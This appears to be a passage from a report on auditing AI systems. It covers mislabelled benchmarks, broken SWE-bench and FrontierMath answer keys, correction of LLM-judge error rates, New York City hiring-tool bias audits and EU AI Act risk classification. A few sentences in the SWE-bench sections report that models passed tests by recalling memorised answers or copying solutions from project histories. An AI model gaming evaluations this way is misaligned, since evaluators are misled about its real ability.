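Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used an algorithm that compares each label with a trained model's predictions and flags the labels most likely to be wrong. Five paid crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item. If fewer than three accepted the existing label, the researchers counted it as an error. For the two datasets with the most flags, they checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

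The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. From this, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. The rate ranged from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of quick sketches, and was about 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the items the algorithm did not flag.

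The workers were not a perfect check on the algorithm either. They saw its suggested label next to the original one, which may have influenced them. When the researchers reviewed the results themselves, they found that all five workers could agree on a wrong correction, although they thought this was rare.

### Programming tests that reject working code

More recent benchmarks have had much higher error rates, even after experts reviewed them. In SWE-bench, a model receives a problem report from an open-source software project and has to fix the code. Its fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which the project's programmers submitted with the original human fix to check that particular change. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

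OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details the model could not have known, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the problem description.

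The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems reviewed in this audit. It represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Because OpenAI chose problems that a good model often failed, it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient. The extra team rechecked only reported flaws, so it could remove false alarms but could not find flaws the engineers had overlooked.

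OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since a developer whose scores have stopped rising would prefer to blame the benchmark. But it published examples that any programmer can check, and some of its evidence counts against its own models. A wrong answer key can reveal that a model has seen the answers, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the audit identified as almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning shows that it remembered, from the software's later release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not.

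Auditors who relied on other people's opinions of SWE-bench Verified would have received conflicting advice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark and described its error rate as relatively low. The page for Epoch AI's results on it now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

Tests can also be too lenient. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers of the software projects would refuse about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed fixes for 95 of the 500 problems, from three of the twelve projects. They also judged the original human fixes, and METR adjusted its result for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. A maintainer may refuse working code for its style, and the AI agents had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would, so the share refused is not the tests' error rate. Still, a reader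 who takes a 60% score to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real problems will probably overestimate how useful the model is.

### The replacement had the same fault

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Outside evaluators were also using it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the benchmark on a public dashboard because it considered the benchmark a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

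OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

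The engineers were a better check than the crowd workers because they had to form their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis, while the crowd workers saw the algorithm's suggestion from the start. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. But both reviews began with the same 286 tasks, so neither could find faults in the other 445. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

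Models pass some of the broken tasks, so an auditor can't correct a score on this benchmark by assuming that they fail them all. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, but the engineers judged only 65.9% to be sound. By their count, at least 14% of the tasks were broken and passed anyway, and by the agents' count at least 8% were. Incomplete tests can explain some of these passes, because the engineers thought that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was a test that an unfinished fix could pass. Others may be lucky guesses or memorised answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

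According to VentureBeat, another outside check, by the company Datacurve, found that the benchmark's automatic tests gave the wrong verdict on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed. That figure is close to OpenAI's 30% but doesn't confirm it, because Datacurve counted attempts and OpenAI counted tasks. A broken task's tests can still give the right verdict on many attempts, so the two figures could differ widely and both be correct.

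### FrontierMath and its reviewers

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that specialists wrote and reviewed. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). That may not be the share of problems with wrong answers, because the revision also changed the wording of problems, according to systems-analysis.ru.

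According to Systems-analysis.ru, the benchmark had already gone through blind peer review and a second review of 35 problems, which found two wrong answers. *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* (Miller, 2026) gives the earlier estimate of the error rate as 7% to 10%. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a fair sample of 35 should have contained about 12. So unless the sample was unusually good, the second reviewers missed most of the errors in it. This is understandable if they read the author's solution instead of spending hours or days solving each problem themselves. An auditor should therefore ask what the reviewers of an answer key did, because the number of reviewers can give a false impression of how carefully anyone checked it.

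According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI posted that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar. Northcutt and colleagues also found that corrections did not change the ranking of models on the two image benchmarks they examined. The old answer keys might have been safe for an auditor who only wanted to know which of two models was better, but they could easily have misled one who wanted to know whether a model had reached a fixed level of ability.

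### Why strong systems lose the most

When the answer key is wrong on a question, only models that answer correctly lose a point. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of questions, spread evenly between easy and hard ones, and no model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| Questions the model really gets right | Its score | Points lost | Share of recorded failures that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
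| 30% | 27% | 3 | 4% |
| 60% | 54% | 6 | 13% |
| 90% | 81% | 9 | 47% |
| 98% | 88.2% | 9.8 | 83% |

The labeling errors hardly matter for the weakest model, but most of the strongest model's recorded failures are really successes, and even a model that answers every question correctly can't score above 90%. The difference is even greater if the errors are concentrated in the hardest questions, because a weak model would have failed those questions anyway. This also helps explain why OpenAI found so many flawed tests among the problems that o3 kept failing.

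Strong models can also benefit from a wrong answer key if they have learned its mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image models agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse than the smaller ones on the same images once people had corrected the labels. With corrected labels, the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by just 6%. The researchers think the larger models had learned systematic mistakes in the labelling. GPT-5.2 similarly succeeded on nearly impossible programming tasks, though it seems to have remembered particular answers rather than learned a pattern of mistakes.

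Wrong answer keys are dangerous for an auditor who treats a low score as reassurance, because they hide more ability as models become more capable. In the imaginary audit of a chatbot's knowledge of chemical weapons, a chemist could recheck the questions that the chatbot failed, starting with those where several strong models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Their agreement wouldn't prove the key wrong, because the models may share a misconception.

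Rechecking only the failures can raise a score but never lower it. That is acceptable when the auditor wants to avoid underestimating a danger. If a developer uses the score to advertise how useful its model is, the auditor should recheck a random sample of passes too.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

A chatbot's replies usually have no answer key, so a grader has to label each one. Graders make mistakes, but an auditor that knows how often they do can correct the overall rate calculated from their labels. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

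Suppose a grader looks for harmful replies. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true rate of harmful replies is R, correct flags make up sensitivity × R of all replies. False flags make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − R). Adding them gives

flagged rate = sensitivity × R + (1 − specificity) × (1 − R)

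and solving for R gives

R = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Now suppose the grader flags 1.2% of 10,000 replies, or 120, and has a sensitivity of 0.80. The result depends heavily on its specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected rate | Harmful replies | Flags that are correct | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.88% | 88 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.990 | 0.25% | 25 | 20 | 100 |
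| 0.985 | Negative, reported as zero | – | – | – |

In the last row, the grader would be expected to flag 150 replies even if all 10,000 were harmless. It flagged only 120, so the formula gives −0.4%. A negative rate is impossible, and auditors usually report it as zero. That zero doesn't show that the system is safe. The grader may have made unusually few false flags by chance, or its specificity may be higher than the auditor thought.

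Specificity this high is hard to measure precisely. If an auditor gave the grader 1,000 replies known to be harmless and it flagged 10, the estimated specificity would be 0.990, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.982 to 0.995, which covers every row of the table. When flags are this rare, it is often better to have an expert read all 120 flagged replies. If 70 are harmful, dividing by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimate of about 88 harmful replies in total, and the auditor no longer needs to know the specificity. The auditor still needs the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the missed cases are scattered among 9,880 replies that nobody has read.

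The same formula works for human graders if a more reliable person relabels a sample. But human labels are usually the standard for judging a model grader, so mistakes in them affect the correction. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited models that recommend titles from a catalogue, and people labelled those titles on a form that showed the model judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with the judge. If they do, the judge looks more accurate than it is.

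### Tests of the correction on model judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that act as judges. It also gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Many published evaluations leave this uncertainty out. A simulation used a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test answers, and 200 human-labelled answers for measuring the judge's errors. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

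They then tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of replies, and they treated the human votes as correct. Across 100 random splits of the data, with 10% of the votes used to measure the judge's errors, the correction reduced the average bias in the estimated win rate for all six models. But the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

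Lee and colleagues also asked whether an auditor with a limited number of human labels should use a model judge or just average the human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to give a less variable estimate than the human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85 to help even when the true rate is 50%, and about 0.99 when the true rate is 1%, as it might be for harmful replies. Model judges are therefore least useful for estimating how often rare harms occur, although they can still help an auditor find examples.

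*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also shows how much can depend on a few human labels. In that study, a model decided whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of the 70 pairs that people had labelled similar and 91 of the 94 they had labelled dissimilar. The researchers used these figures to correct rates across 65,704 pairs, and reported a rate of zero whenever the model had marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. That threshold comes from the model's three mistakes on the 94 dissimilar pairs, and the 95% interval for its specificity (the share of dissimilar pairs it recognises) runs from about 0.91 to 0.99. The researchers accounted for this uncertainty in their confidence intervals.

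The recommender audit had even less evidence to work with. For its film catalogue, the specificity estimate rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The researchers sensibly kept the raw rates as their main result. Their judge also made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out and left the overall rate only 4 percentage points too low. A judge can therefore estimate the overall rate fairly accurately while mislabelling many individual items, which matters if the auditor plans to quote those items as examples.

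### A grader's error rates may not transfer

Measuring a grader's mistakes takes expert time, so an auditor may want to do it once and use the result for every system. Lee and colleagues show that this works, however much the systems differ in accuracy, if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is actually correct. But that assumption can fail when systems write differently, even if the grader stays the same.

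For example, a grader might have a specificity of 0.999 on plainly harmless replies and 0.80 on harmless replies that look suspicious, such as ordinary chemistry lessons. If 2% of one chatbot's harmless replies look suspicious, the grader's overall specificity is 0.995. A second chatbot explains more chemistry, so 7% of its harmless replies look suspicious and the specificity drops to 0.985. If the second chatbot never writes anything harmful, the grader will still flag 1.5% of its replies. An auditor who corrects that rate using the specificity measured on the first chatbot will report that 1.3% of the replies are harmful.

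Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and other models judged their answers. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But the judge Mistral Large was far worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the same error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction made the error larger, and nothing in the interval indicated that the result was wrong.

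The formula amplifies such mistakes because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This number is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a number that small can turn a slight mismatch into a large error.

Measuring the judge separately on each model removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the average of the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it, relying on them less when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions for the older correction, and Fiedler credits the paper with showing that PPI++ usually gives more precise results. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly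 put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true difference.

Error rates measured on one model's output do sometimes hold for another's. The judge in the recommender audit came from the same company as one of the four models it judged, so the researchers checked whether it favoured that model. It underestimated the rate by almost the same amount for that model's titles (4.1 points) as for the others (3.9 points). This is only limited evidence that the judge was impartial, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out within each figure and the labellers had seen the judge's verdicts.

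An auditor must label some outputs from each system to find out whether error rates carry over, which offsets part of the saving. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion if they differ much between models. This may not be enough when two models are nearly equal. On mathematics questions, the two models were 0.3 points apart and the judges seemed similarly accurate on both, yet using the same error rates for both led to the confident but false conclusion that Gemma was behind.

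### Experts who write the criteria but don't grade

When a model judge is tested against experts, it matters which experts were used and what they did. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which senior specialists discuss sample outputs in interviews, and a small internal group turns the interviews into written standards. Other experts, mostly different people, use the standards to label a larger set of outputs. Engineers then adjust a model judge until it reproduces those labels, after which it works without the experts.

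Turning expert interviews into a written standard lets a few experts influence thousands of verdicts, but the standard may not capture what they meant. A chemist might say in an interview that a reply is dangerous if it removes a serious obstacle for an amateur. If the written standard becomes "gives specific quantities", the labellers may agree almost perfectly and the judge may match them, while a reply that explains how to avoid the usual mistake without giving quantities goes unflagged. People can apply a wrong standard consistently, so high agreement doesn't show that the standard is right. The auditor could check the standard by asking the chemist to grade a small sample without using it.

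Goldfarb and colleagues bring senior experts back in when labellers disagree, and they revise unclear standards. When they tried the method on AI news reporting, the experts' agreement on neutrality was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge scored 0.86 against the experts' agreed labels, on a different scale that combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its flags that are right. Goldfarb and colleagues all belong to Forum AI, the organisation that develops these judges, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than their own figures.

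### When experts disagree about the right label

Every correction above assumes that each item has one true label. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human disagreement as absent or already settled, but it is often present and unresolved. The crowd workers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels but agreed on a single replacement for only 1,428 of them. For the rest, they thought that both suggested labels fitted or that neither did, or they reached no majority. Northcutt and colleagues left these items out when they calculated corrected scores, because nobody could say what the correct answer was.

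Another look will settle a disagreement caused by a careless labeller, and rewriting the standard can settle one caused by vague wording. But experts may understand each other perfectly and still disagree about how much help to an attacker is too much, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". They pass the item to a larger group and, if that group can't agree, take a majority vote. The vote produces a label that a judge can learn from, but it doesn't show that the minority was wrong. It also discards useful information when the minority knows more, as when only one of three chemists recognises an unusual route to a poison.

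An auditor can instead report how the result depends on the rule for settling disagreements. Suppose three experts read 1,000 replies. All three call 6 of them harmful, exactly two call another 5 harmful, and only one calls another 9 harmful. The rate of harmful replies is 0.6% if the auditor requires unanimity, 1.1% by majority vote, and 2% if one expert's judgment is enough. The system passes under all three rules if the safety policy allows up to 3%, but only under unanimity if the limit is 1%. Further testing of the system can't settle which rule to use, so whoever wrote the policy should decide, preferably before anyone sees the results.

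## What can a bias audit show with hiring data and group labels supplied by others?

In a bias audit, the auditor compares how a system treats different groups, such as men and women or applicants of different races, and relies on someone else's record of who belongs to which group. New York City's Local Law 144 has required such audits since July 2023 for software that screens or scores candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits for commercial algorithms.

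### How the city measures bias

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) tells auditors to calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and then its impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

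If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of an interview, and the ratio would not show this.

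Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the "four-fifths rule"), but this is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't establish whether an employer discriminated.

### Where the data come from

An auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, and may combine records from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it also gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that did not come from real use. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how the data was produced.

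The calculations exclude applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The rules require the summary to include the number of these applicants, but not how many of them the tool selected. The auditor may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate.

In one of DCWP's worked examples, an employer asks the tool's vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor records from several employers. The auditor may therefore never deal with the people who collected the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm or what evidence they should collect.

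| Input | Usual supplier | What the auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Selections or scores | Employer or vendor | The arithmetic; whether the records match what the tool did, but only with access to the tool or its logs |
| Sex and race | Applicants, through the employer | Whether totals agree between tables; hardly ever whether one person's label is right |
| Other employers' records | Vendor | Which employers contributed, if the vendor identifies them; whether the vendor left some out, only with a full client list |
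| Test data | Employer, vendor or auditor | How someone made the data; whether they resemble real applicants, only with real records to compare |
| Number of applicants of unknown group | Employer or vendor | Whether known and unknown applicants add up to the total in the tool's logs |

The arithmetic is worth checking, because even DCWP's example contains a mistake. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants and 204 selections, for an impact ratio of 0.97. Its table by race and sex lists 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selections, which would make the ratio 0.84. The first table has 32 more selections but only 13 more applicants, so the additional applicants can't account for the difference. The totals by sex match the lower figures, so the table by race is probably wrong. An auditor could find this kind of mistake in real data without access to the tool.

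### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. These were published in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used.

Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. In one case, a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores. With enough applicants, random scores from the same range give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the tool is. Combining historical data is legal, but readers often could not tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. For example, four companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue posted reports that seemed to include results from the same analyses.

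In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with missing data could change each ratio. Their method can be applied to the DCWP example. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27, so Black applicants would have a higher selection rate than the group with the highest recorded rate.

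In the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the others. These percentages show how many low ratios the missing data could hide, and the true number may be much smaller.

An auditor can often narrow the range, because the employer should know whether the tool selected each applicant whose group is unknown. Suppose it selected 120 of the 250, about the same rate as for everyone else. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.88, but it could be lower if most of the 130 rejected were Black and most of the 120 selected were not.

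### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues examined how many employers had published bias audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified the students' findings and invited the employers to correct errors. They counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about their use of automated hiring tools. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

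The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their inquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell students, so other parts of the job market may differ.

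Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. There is evidence that employers published selectively, although the tools may in fact produce few ratios that low. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

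Employers have a reason to keep poor results private. A low ratio gives federal investigators and rejected applicants evidence against the employer, while the city's penalty for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, so a lawyer may reasonably think that publishing is the greater risk. If employers withhold poor results, the published audits can make hiring tools look fairer than they are, even when every figure is correct.

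Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their larger collection. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it appears to, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8. The finding also shows that some employers publish unfavourable figures.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

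The Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, made test calls to the city's complaint line and examined DCWP's review of 32 companies with published audits. DCWP had found little non-compliance among them, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Most of the test calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

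DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because the agency relied mainly on complaints and received few, and applicants often can't tell whether the law covers the tool that rejected them. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult technical experts, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to investigate all of the Comptroller's findings.

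The city has since given DCWP more staff, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

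### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Sometimes nobody has recorded the group labels an analyst needs. American car-loan and credit-card companies must show that they don't discriminate by race, but they generally can't require applicants to state their race. Regulators have therefore inferred applicants' race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places.

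Suppose groups A and B are the same size. A certain surname is three times as common in group A, and members of group B are twice as likely to live in a certain neighbourhood. BISG assumes that surname and address are independent within each group, so the odds that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood belongs to group A are 3 × ½ = 1.5, a probability of 60%.

The analyst still has to decide what to do with the 60%. One common method gives people a definite label if their probability is above a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and leaves out everyone else. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why this often exaggerates differences. In its example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one of the same size. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and everyone else belongs to group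 B. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. With a threshold of 50%, the analyst labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B, and finds a gap of 100 points. The gap grows because the members of group B mislabelled as A all received loans, while the members of group A mislabelled as B were all refused.

Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead. Each resident of the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B. This gives the exact gap here because the lender treats both groups alike within each neighbourhood. If members of group A also did better than their neighbours from group B, weighting would understate the gap.

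They tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. The public data contained no surnames, so they estimated race using only the racial composition of each neighbourhood. The threshold method exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted method understated them. A threshold of 90% left 63% of applicants without a label. Lower thresholds exaggerated the gaps less, but partly because two opposite errors offset each other, so lowering the threshold would not be a reliable fix in other datasets.

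The same information that lets an analyst infer race can let a hiring tool discriminate. Since January 2026, Illinois has therefore barred employers that use AI in employment decisions from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

### How wrong labels can hide a gap or create one

Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of one group and 60% of another group of the same size. The true impact ratio is 0.67. If a random quarter of each group is mislabeled as the other, the first group's observed rate becomes 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60%, or 45%. The second group's becomes 55%, and the observed ratio rises to 0.82.

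| Share of each group with the wrong label | Observed selection rates | Observed impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% and 60% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 42% and 58% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 44% and 56% | 0.79 |
| 25% | 45% and 55% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 50% and 50% | 1.00 |

Once more than about 22% of the labels are wrong, this tool's measured ratio rises above the customary threshold of 0.8. Collecting data on more applicants doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong ratio more precise. An auditor that knows the error rate can correct the ratio much as it would correct for a grader's mistakes, but only if the labeling errors are unrelated to who was selected.

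When errors are related to selection, even a few can have the opposite effect. Suppose there are again 100 people in each group, selected at 40% and 60%, but ten selected people from the first group are labelled as members of the second, and ten rejected people from the second as members of the first. Only a tenth of the labels are wrong, but the observed rates are now 30% and 70%, and the ratio drops from 0.67 to 0.43. An auditor can't tell from the error rate alone how much the errors distort the ratio. It also has to know who was mislabelled, which requires some applicants whose true group is on record.

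### Are these audits worth having?

Wright and colleagues defend the law despite its flaws. They think it is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had given up the tools even without enforcement. Dropping the tools may not reduce discrimination, since the people who take over screening may be more biased than the software. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human reviewers, so applicants can't compare the two.

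The audits are useful because they give outsiders something to check. Without the published tables, Gerchick and colleagues could not have shown how much depended on missing data, and the Comptroller's staff would have had no audits to compare with DCWP's review. An unfavourable result is also useful. If most applicants reported their own sex and race, a ratio well below 0.8 in a large sample is good reason to investigate the tool, because an employer has little motive to invent such a result. The same ratio calls for more caution if someone inferred the labels from addresses, since that method can exaggerate a gap.

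The audits mislead mainly when companies treat a favourable ratio as proof of fairness. Gerchick and colleagues found one vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group or say whether any were missing. Another audit used only test data and marked all its results green. One auditor said tools had "passed" although demographic data were missing for most applicants.

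Employers could avoid most of these problems by claiming less. An audit with good records can support the claim that a tool selected women at 0.98 times the rate of men among applicants whose sex was known. It can't show that the tool treats disabled or older applicants fairly, because the law requires no figures for them. If the records came from other companies, the audit may not describe how the tool works for the employer that posted it, because that employer may set a different passing score.

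## Who decides which risk category a system belongs to, and can an auditor question it?

Employers in New York decide for themselves whether the city's law covers their hiring software, and a tool they decide is not covered may never reach an auditor. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, leaves a similar decision to the companies that sell AI systems, which the Act calls providers. A provider is usually the developer, but it can also be a company that sells a system under its own name after having someone else build it.

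A system's risk category determines most of what an auditor can check. If software that sorts job applications is "high-risk", its provider must manage the risks, check the training data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. An auditor can compare the provider's work with each of these requirements. If the software is not high-risk, none of them applies, and an auditor hired to check compliance may have little to examine except the provider's reasons for deciding that it isn't.

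### From intended purpose to a list of uses

Classification starts from the system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The provider specifies this purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring these descriptions to be consistent, and warns that a disclaimer or a narrow description will not keep a system out of the high-risk category. An auditor can therefore check whether what the provider tells customers matches the technical documentation, even without access to the system.

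A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. A component that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

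Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(2) covers a system in one of these areas only if its particular use is listed, and some closely related uses are not.

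| Area | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely | Only confirming that a person is who they claim to be |
| Essential services | Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Detecting financial fraud |
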